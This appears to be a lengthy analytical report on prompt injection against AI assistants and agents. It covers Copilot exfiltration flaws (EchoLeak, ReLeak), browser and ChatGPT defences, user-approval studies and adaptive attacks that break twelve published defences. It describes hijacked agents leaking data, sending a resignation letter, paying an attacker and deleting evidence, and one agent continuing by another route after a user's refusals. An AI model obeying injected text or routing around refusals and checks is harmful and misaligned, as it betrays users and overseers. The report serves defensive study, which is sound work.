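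Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta: it retrieved text from outsiders' emails, had access to the organisation's private content, and had a path for requests to leave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the researchers' controlled test, in which a malicious email led the assistant to fetch data from elsewhere in the organisation and include it in a request that an attacker could observe. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, but both recorded that an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user.

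Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the register's entry, marks the product as an exclusively hosted service, so customers had no installation to update. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that customers had nothing further to do.

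Only Microsoft could repair the flaw. An individual user could have done almost nothing to protect herself, and the standard advice about suspicious email, not to click links or open attachments, would not have helped. Her employer could have restricted which files Copilot was able to reach, so that a successful attacker got less. It could also have kept Copilot away from any mailbox that receives mail from outside, though that would have removed much of the reason for having it.

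### ReLeak

Similar flaws followed in the same product. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a vulnerability that could expose emails and authentication codes (OECD, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, 2026). The attack required one click on a prepared link, and The Next Web reports that it worked despite the enterprise version's additional guardrails. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* states that the company had fully mitigated the problem and that users did not need to take any action.

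On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click flaws. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as evidence of how text injected in an email can still lead to data theft a year after EchoLeak. In each case, an ordinary question to Copilot was enough to bring an unread malicious email into the model's input. Data could then leak through an image, a document Copilot had created, or code Copilot ran.

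The third flaw is the clearest case of a product limit failing. Copilot ran the code in a sandbox that was supposed to block network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that this block was a documented feature, but the researchers got past it. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, and that Microsoft's separate protections against prompt injection stopped none of the three attacks.

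Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on September 17 and the other two flaws on November 11 and 15, roughly three months after the reports. A central fix reaches every customer at once, but no customer can get it early, and few can have known they needed this one. Cato knows of no real attacks that used any of the three flaws. It sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in its verdict that "too little progress has been made", but Microsoft accepted the findings and changed its service.

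Willison observed that suppliers usually respond to such reports by closing the route the data took. Copilot's record shows why closing one route at a time is a weak defence. Loading images, writing files and running code were all useful features, but each gave data another way to leave. A supplier that allows data to go only to a short list of destinations doesn't have to identify every destination to block, although it still has to enforce the list correctly.

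### Agents in Chrome

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading a user's data on another. An origin is roughly a site's address. An agent that works inside the browser can undo this separation by reading a site where the user is logged in and then typing into another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, the Chrome security team's answer to this problem.

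For each task, Chrome's design keeps one list of origins that the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. The browser can block content from all other origins, such as a hostile advertisement, before it reaches the model. Data from origins on either list can be sent only to origins on the second. A fixed check also restricts the web addresses the model generates to known public ones.

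The browser enforces the lists, but a model helps to decide what goes on them. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a version of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The critic also checks each proposed action against the user's goal. Like the output filter that did best in the Gemini tests, it is a separate model that judges an action without reading the unfiltered web content, but it can still make a mistake. The first release simplified the design by using a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

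Google runs automated attacks against the browser and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of these boundaries. Parker gives no attack success rates and doesn't say how many ordinary tasks the limits prevent, so we can judge the design but not how well it performs.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks Chrome's agent to pay the print shop through her bank's website. Her webmail and her bank are both relevant to the task, so both go on the list, and the stranger's message comes in with the rest of her mail. The list should keep the agent from taking her correspondence to some third site, but it doesn't prevent a payment to the wrong account through her bank's website. The critic may not catch that payment either, because she did ask for one. Chrome also asks for confirmation before the agent enters certain sensitive sites, including banks, and the agent tries to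 stop again before a payment so that the user can approve it or complete it herself. Whether this prevents the wrong payment depends on whether she checks the account number.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI focuses on limiting how data can leave ChatGPT. According to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it launched Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests out of OpenAI's network.

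OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, gave a longer list of restrictions in December 2026. The setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode and stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse. Images might not appear in ordinary replies. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps where these conflict with its protections. Shopping agents are unavailable.

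OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still reach the model in a saved page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. It also doesn't guarantee that data can never leave, because connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features may let it out.

Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because its restrictions are fixed and don't depend on the judgement of an AI system that an attacker might subvert. He considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making an assistant much less useful. He is probably right if the alternative is an assistant that can't read private data or outside text. But the setting also disables agent mode, so anyone who wants an agent still loses a lot.

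He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief, although OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users and first aimed it at people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. His inference seems fair, because OpenAI acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry has not yet fully addressed. It labels these features "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them. One is network access in Codex, where a developer can restrict the agent to a list of approved domains. Lockdown Mode does not affect that access, so a firm that uses both ChatGPT and Codex has to set limits in each.

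In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch off connected apps, and an administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing changes through an app unless the administrator is confident that a malicious outsider could not see the result. By that standard, the bookkeeper's assistant may save a draft reply in the firm's own mailbox but should not email an unknown address. The advice is about leaks, so the administrator needs a separate rule about who can receive money.

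### Intent, outside tools and self-hosted agents

A platform can work out what a user wants only from her words and actions. If the bookkeeper's assistant sends a price list to an address the firm has never used, it may be answering a new customer or leaking data to a competitor. A fixed limit treats both messages alike. The supplier can block such messages, allow them or ask the user, but blocking them will annoy a firm that gets new customers every day.

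Users also add tools that the assistant's supplier did not design. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes this easy, and Willison objects that it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. Even one tool can provide the whole trifecta. He describes GitHub's MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes to code.

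Meta suggests that suppliers could declare which of its three properties each tool involves, so that software could block a dangerous combination or ask for approval. This would help prevent careless combinations but would not protect against a supplier that makes a false declaration.

A list of approved sites has a related weakness, because it lets in whatever those sites send. Alibaba Cloud's requests for local data, which The Hacker News reported in December 2026, came from a service the developer had chosen to use. A network limit that allowed the service would have let the requests in and, if the agent complied, let its reply out.

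When people run an agent on their own computer, perhaps with an open model and tools from several sources, no supplier can repair a flaw for them the way Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The operating system can still confine the agent to a separate account, a sandbox or a short list of network addresses, so Willison's warning that suppliers can do nothing to protect people who combine tools themselves is a little too strong. Owners have to set up these limits themselves, and those who know how can make them stricter than any commercial default and keep a complete log. Without such limits, an agent that runs under the bookkeeper's ordinary account can normally open every file that she can.

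## What users can and cannot do

The bookkeeper can't retrain the model or redesign the assistant, but she can choose which accounts to connect, how to word her requests and which actions to approve. Some of these choices, such as leaving the firm's bank account unconnected, keep protecting her without further effort. Others depend on her attention every time the assistant acts, and the evidence suggests that people don't manage this well.

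### The suppliers' advice

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* give users much the same advice. The table combines their main points and sorts them by how often the user has to act.

| Advice | When the user has to act |
|---|---|
| Use a separate browser profile with no access to bank, health or government accounts | Once |
| Give the agent access only to the data it needs | Once, with occasional reviews |
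| Keep the agent logged out of websites where possible | At the start of each task |
| Ask for something specific | At the start of each task |
| Keep to trusted sites | Whenever the agent goes somewhere new |
| Read the details before confirming an action | At every approval prompt |
| Stop the agent if it visits unexpected sites or changes the subject | Throughout |

Some of this advice is hard to apply to an email assistant. The bookkeeper trusts her webmail site, but anyone can put text in it by emailing her. Anthropic also advises against using its browser agent to manage financial accounts or to open work accounts that hold sensitive company data. This is sound, but a bookkeeper who follows it can't use the agent to pay invoices.

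A specific request gives hostile text less room to determine the agent's action, but it doesn't guarantee safety. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found against its browser agent. The attacker placed a malicious email in a test mailbox. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, which is about as narrow as a request to an email assistant can be, but the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this kind.

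### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

Neither figure proves that people are careless, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve those 97. Testing whether people read the prompts requires showing them a command they should refuse.

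A research vendor hired by Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses to review actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

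A person would have added little to the classifier. It let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. A person checking everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. People who reach their fiftieth prompt may also be the ones who click fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. And Anthropic published the study to support a feature that removes most of the prompts. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a real user could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

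Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt had not made clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

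Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee said that after they refused several requests, the agent continued by another route, and they couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. The study also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving.

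### Whether people notice a hijacked agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people, most of them regular AI users. Each participant did three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had compromised in every task. Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

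The rate was 8.6% when participants saw only a notice at the start of the session. It rose to 20% when a reminder accompanied every reply, and to 25% when an alert interrupted the user at a suspicious output and required a response. In that last group, the software had already found the problem and pointed to it. Far fewer participants could correctly describe the attack (2.7% in the group that saw only the opening notice).

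The value of an interruption depended heavily on the task. The table gives the percentage who noticed something in four of the nine scenarios.

| Task | Notice at the start | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from web searches | 9.8 | 50 |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3 | 40 |
| Handling email | 9.3 | 15 |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9 | 15 |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A reader can see at a glance that a cover letter is odd, but has to do some work to find out whether an email is genuine. The bookkeeper has to do the harder kind of check.

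The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because the paper gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in others, and groups this small give only rough results for single scenarios. The low overall rate is more reliable. About three-quarters of participants had said they could spot problems with AI, but those who were more confident did no better. Some warnings may even have backfired. People who saw the stronger ones and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warning as a sign of a well-made product.

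People also miss an agent's mistakes when no attacker is involved. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible error. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have revealed it, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) points the other way. It studied manipulative website designs, such as a pre-ticked box that adds a purchase. Participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of an OpenAI agent doing eight others, skipping ahead when they disagreed with an action. They avoided the tricks more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone, although overseeing it narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. Supervision can evidently work when the trick is on the screen and the supervisor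 has nothing else to do.

A prompt injection often leaves less for the user to see. In the email scenario used by Li and colleagues, the agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. Many successful attacks in the Arena contest also left no sign in the agent's final reply. OpenAI's Watch Mode keeps the user present by pausing the agent on sensitive sites if the user switches to another tab, but a payment form with the wrong account number still looks normal.

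### What phishing training achieves

Employers have spent years training people to recognise phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees each received a simulated phishing email roughly once a month. The organisation had randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

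Training reduced the share of people who clicked on a given email by an average of 1.7 percentage points. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the emails, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, but nearly 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The centre's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, however recently an employee had taken it.

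More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although Ho and colleagues point out that completing a static page brought no such benefit.

For users, phishing and prompt injection are similar: security is a distraction from the job, nearly every message is harmless, and an attacker who fails can try a more convincing story. The medical centre's phishing trial therefore gives little reason to expect much from a course on spotting hijacked agents. Li and colleagues propose letting users experience simulated attacks, because over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack under the stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. But phishing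 simulations already teach people by letting them fail harmlessly, and the medical centre measured people's later behaviour rather than their stated intentions.

The comparison with phishing overstates how well users can protect themselves. Someone who receives a phishing email has the evidence in front of her, while the bookkeeper may never open the message that misleads her assistant. According to Li and colleagues, users of an assistant also start asking "Is this done?" instead of "Is this safe?"

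It is too harsh in another respect. The bookkeeper can withhold a permission from her assistant, and the limit holds even when she isn't paying attention, whereas no employer can switch off an employee's ability to type her password into a false website. A well-designed approval prompt can also give her the relevant facts just before the damage would occur, while the medical centre's lessons came after the click. The trial measured the effect of teaching, so it provides little evidence about permissions or approval prompts.

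### When ignoring the advice makes sense

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who reject security advice are behaving rationally, although security specialists have often blamed users for being lazy. The advice is meant to protect them from the direct harm of attacks, but the effort of following it is a much larger indirect burden, and the benefit is often speculative.

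Suppose the bookkeeper receives 50 approval prompts a day and needs 15 seconds to check each one properly. Over 220 working days, that takes about 46 hours, which at $30 an hour costs the firm nearly $1,400 a year. If not checking carries a 5% chance each year of a $5,000 loss, the expected loss is only $250, so even flawless checking would cost more than five times what it saved.

The conclusion reverses if the assistant can move $100,000 or if attacks become common. It also depends on who bears the losses. If the firm bears them and the bookkeeper has to do the tedious checking, she may reasonably skip a check that the firm would want her to make. The argument is also much weaker against a choice made only once. If leaving the bank account unconnected takes a minute, the effort is negligible, although she then has to make the payments herself.

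If users saw two prompts a day instead of 50, the same checking would take less than two hours a year. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore at least as important as persuading people to read them.

### Prompts that people can answer

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo the action, and that actions that are hard to reverse should get a stronger warning or a second confirmation. An email assistant could then save a draft without asking but stop for confirmation before sending a payment.

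A prompt should also make the right answer easy to find. "Allow payment of $840?" gives the bookkeeper nothing to check against. A better prompt would show her that the account number comes from an email that arrived this morning, that the firm has never paid this account, and that the ledger lists a different one for the print shop. Software that labels data, as CaMeL and FIDES do, already records the first of these facts. The interface should take all three facts from the labels and the ledger rather than from the model's explanation, which the hostile message may have influenced.

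People seem to engage more with some questions than others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would catch an attack.

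Users would avoid some interruptions by setting permissions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents. Michael and Roesner found that permissions set earlier might not suit a later situation, and that users often had to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they couldn't inspect.

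In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review by its classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Like the output filter that did best in the Gemini tests, the classifier reads none of the text the agent has fetched, so it too could miss a wrong account number in a payment the user had asked for. In an early test on 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic warned against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

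Aljumaily and colleagues also added approval prompts to their simulation of a model that always obeys the attacker. Without prompts, their strictest code had let an attack through in 23% of cases. Asking a person to approve only the most dangerous actions didn't help, because the code had already blocked those. Also asking about less dangerous actions whenever the agent had read untrusted text lowered the figure to 9%, but required an average of 0.57 prompts per ordinary task.

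Without the code, the compromised model could repeat its requests until the human reviewer approved one, and it managed a severe action in every case. Even a reviewer who never tired failed in 93% of cases. Limiting the number of requests, and automatically refusing any beyond the limit, restored some protection. The simulation assumes a reviewer who starts out catching 90% of harmful requests. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit of adding a person.

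Poor review might also affect later models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that if companies train agents partly on users' approvals, a tired user who accepts any fluent explanation will teach the agent to produce fluent explanations. The paper presents this as a risk to guard against and has not measured it.

### Asking only when the rules require it

Information-flow control can reduce the number of prompts, because software that tracks where data came from can allow safe actions without asking the user. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present Prudentia, an agent that builds on FIDES. FIDES enforces its policies without showing them to the planning model, so the model may read untrusted text unnecessarily and have its next action blocked. Prudentia gives the model the policies and the labels, and requires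 it to justify reading any untrusted text before doing so.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, Prudentia can ask once whether the email is trustworthy and then carry out all ten, whereas an ordinary design might ask for approval ten times.

The researchers tested four designs on the AgentDojo benchmark. The table shows the results with o3-mini, an OpenAI model. The middle column gives the total approvals needed across all the tasks each agent completed.

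| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 32 | 36 |
| FIDES | 19 | 50 |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59 |

Most of the reduction in approvals here came from labels, policies and FIDES's method of hiding text, and Prudentia reduced them only a little further. With another model, o4-mini, the difference was larger, with Prudentia needing 19 approvals and FIDES 37. A small part of that gap arises because only approvals in completed tasks were counted, and Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%).

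The WASP benchmark tests browser agents against attacks in simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Injected text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. However, the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read a stranger's text to decide what to do. WASP is therefore an easy test for this design, and a task such as paying an invoice from an email would be harder.

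Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person will recognise and stop any harmful action that reaches her. Vouching for a whole email relies even more on her judgement, since one careless click gives the sender's text the user's authority for everything that follows. The email might also contain text she can't see. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work but suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data.

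### The case for relying on users

Some protection can only come from the user. Only the bookkeeper knows for certain whether she meant to pay a new supplier or send a price list to an unfamiliar address. An attacker also cannot use the assistant to reach an account she never connected to it, however badly the assistant's defences fail.

The suppliers defend their advice in similar terms. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved", and offers steps that make attacks harder. It says that its confirmations and Watch Mode keep users aware and in control. Anthropic tells users that the risk "is not zero" and that they remain responsible for everything its browser agent does for them. Yet the agent's side panel approves most actions automatically by default, so users who keep that setting will see few of the actions they are responsible for.

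Willison objects to asking ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions. In a reply to OpenAI's security chief about the company's browser agent, he also worried that talk of several layers of defence would give people a false sense of security while attacks could still get through. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) wrote that he expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed", though he credited Anthropic with being open about the risks.

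His objection to vigilance fits the evidence, because most participants missed attacks even when an alert interrupted them. It applies less to the advice about access, because an agent that isn't logged in to the bank can't make a payment there, whether or not its user knows what a prompt injection is.

Before a first payment to a new supplier, the bookkeeper can still phone the supplier, on a number she found somewhere other than the email, and ask for the account details. Neither the model nor the ledger can do this. The call takes a few minutes, so she will make it only if the assistant limits its questions to new accounts.

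## The defences compared under attackers who adapt

Phoning a new supplier protects the bookkeeper however the stranger words the email. Most software defences depend to some degree on how the attack is worded, and many got their good results in tests that used only one wording.

### What a fixed test measures

Let s(x) be the share of test cases in which a hostile text x succeeds against an application with its defence in place. A fixed test reports s(x₀) for a text x₀ that somebody wrote in advance. An attacker who starts from x₀, tries k more texts and keeps the best one achieves

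max( s(x₀), s(x₁), …, s(x_k) )

which can't be lower than s(x₀) and may be much higher. The fixed result is therefore the least that a patient attacker can expect.

It can also be low for reasons that have little to do with the defence. The designers of a filter can see x₀ while they work, so the filter may just recognise its phrasing. The model may also already resist x₀ without a defence. Ma and colleagues found that the standard fixed attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases, so any defence they added to that model looked almost perfect.

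Even when attackers don't adapt, new test cases sometimes expose weaknesses that didn't appear on old ones. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences using a recent model. On selected AgentDojo cases, no attack succeeded in any configuration, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 17.5% with a model trained by the SecAlign method and 2.5% with CaMeL. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so small differences mean little.

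*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack against each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate across the defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap.

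Researchers saw the same pattern years earlier with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture that someone has altered slightly. Many published defences did well in fixed tests but failed when other researchers adapted the attacks. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers broke thirteen defences that the designers had already tested with their own adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that training on a ready-made set of altered images gave little lasting protection. Meaningful resistance came only when the search for new attacks ran inside the training loop, and it covered only the kinds of attack in that search. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follows the same principle. Simple programs that needed little computation fooled image classifiers better than any person could, whereas in 2025 skilled people were still often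 better than programs at attacking language models.

### Twelve defences and a well-equipped attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks in work presented at USENIX Security in 2026. Ten of the defences address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks. They fall into four families: wording and marking of the prompt, training of the model, filters, and methods that rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

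When attackers adapted, their success rate against Spotlighting rose from about 1% to over 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to keep instructions and data apart, it rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks on StruQ, its predecessor, succeeded in every case tested. The success rate exceeded 90% against three of the four filters when they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reached 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. MELON, one of the defences that rely on a secret, runs the agent a second time with a different request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway. On an open Llama model, attacks against MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the method and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

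Spotlighting's low starting figure of 1% is due in large part to the model it protected, Meta SecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack 95% of the time without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting had little effect even before anyone adapted an attack to it, lowering the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

These rates count a test case as broken if any attempt works. The automated attacker had up to 800 attempts per case but rarely needed that many. In successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts was 13 with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The PIGuard filter more than tripled the median, but an automated attacker can still easily make 46 attempts.

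GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that marking and wording the prompt adds no robustness. That seems too strong for this model, although they believe a larger budget would also have broken it. Each configuration had about 80 cases and the results varied considerably between runs.

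They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. Both people and the automated attacker tried 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker.

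Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge that used MELON, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any of the six models. A rate that low could reasonably reassure a firm that expects one clumsy attack by email a year, but not a supplier with thousands of customers, because a determined group will eventually find text that works and can then send it to every customer.

How much the study should worry a firm depends on what counts as a broken defence. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. They follow the convention in cryptography that a scheme is secure only if the strongest practical attacker fails, and they don't consider a few days of computing time a real barrier. The twelve defences fail by that standard. The study was not designed to measure how hard they are to break,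 and a thief who gets no feedback from the firm's assistant would find them harder to break.

Nasr and colleagues left systems like CaMeL out of the twelve defences they tested because, in most of their scenarios, such a system fixes its plan before it reads the hostile text, so the attack is bound to fail. They add that these systems suit only a limited range of tasks. Their main result is strong evidence against relying on training, marking or filtering alone, but it is not evidence for or against limits outside the model.

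Outsiders can't easily repeat such tests on newer models. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most researchers keep their attack software private for fear of misuse. The one openly available adaptive attacker they could rerun had very low success rates even on older models, while their own automated attacker succeeded in some scenarios on every model they tried. A developer who tests a new product only with the public tool could therefore overestimate its security, as can happen with a fixed test.

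### A cheaper attacker

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to see what an attacker with modest means could do. The attacker has little information about the target, gets only six rounds of revision, and must write one text that works for several different user requests. The main tests cover ten defences and five models on 389 cases from AgentDojo.

On GPT-4o-mini, attack success against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one. Against DataFilter, a language model that deletes suspected instructions from tool results, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The four system-level defences stayed far lower:

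- CaMeL stayed at 0%.
- ROPE, which blocks a sensitive argument unless its value comes from the user, went from 6.4% to 4.4%.
- DRIFT, which plans the tool calls in advance and has a model judge any departure from the plan, went from 2.6% to 6.4%.
- Progent, with its rules for each tool call, went from 8.2% to 7.7%.

Some adaptive rates are lower than the fixed ones, which seems to contradict the formula for a patient attacker. Ma and colleagues required every adaptive attack to be a new text, so their attacker could not reuse x₀. A real attacker could, and should achieve at least the higher of the two rates. The adaptive rates for DRIFT and Progent are probably also too low, because the attacker practised against versions that used a cheaper helper model than the final test did.

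Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 28% of the time here and 71% in the study by Nasr and colleagues, which shows how much depends on the attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker used here succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Doubling the rounds from six to twelve on GPT-4o-mini raised the success rate from 28.0% to 30.8%. Showing the attacker PIGuard's scores lowered it to 23.4%, because the texts became better at passing the filter but worse at persuading the agent. Knowing about a defence therefore does not always help the attacker. The number of attempts and the freedom to write a separate text for each case probably explain more of the gap between the studies.

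The safest defences often stopped the agent from completing ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 67% of them without a defence and 26% with CaMeL. CaMeL reduced task completion the most on four of the five models, while PIGuard reduced it more on the fifth, GPT-5.4-mini. DRIFT lowered completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, but raised it slightly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Progent lowered it by between 4 and 11 points.

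Progent reduced task completion much more on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate there fell from 47% to 7%. With ROPE, the model completed 43% of the same tasks, and attacks succeeded in about 3% of cases. This was the best combination of task completion and security in the study, but several of the study's researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because each set of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies.

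Several of the models are small or old. The most dramatic figures come from GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. On Claude Haiku 4.5, adaptive attacks succeeded in only 1.8% of cases with no defence at all. Adding PIGuard lowered that to 0.8% but reduced utility by 23 points, a poor trade for most firms. A larger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, resisted the fixed attack more than 90% of the time without a defence, yet the adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with PIGuard in place. Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

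### Requests that leave the action open

Attack success rates also differed among Ma and colleagues' three kinds of user request, a difference that an average over all tasks hides. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded in 43% of the fully specified cases, 64% of those with open parameters and 88% of those with an open action.

PIGuard appeared to remove the difference between the three groups, because the fixed attack failed against it in all of them. The adaptive attack succeeded at rates of 17%, 31% and 54%. The rise was steeper for ProtectAI's filter, from 4% to 46%. When a user lets a document decide what action to take, hostile text can pass as ordinary information.

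One test run closely resembles the bookkeeper's case. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard removed the fixed attack from the bill but let through an adapted version that contained no explicit instruction. The agent then paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

System-level defences did not show the same steep rise. On the three models that Ma and colleagues discuss in most detail, attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded in no more than 11% of cases in any group, but on DeepSeek-v4-Flash the rate for Progent reached 21% when the action was open. Part of the safety comes from limiting what the agent can do. For many open requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read information, so an agent told to carry out a to-do list may be safe because it can't do the tasks.

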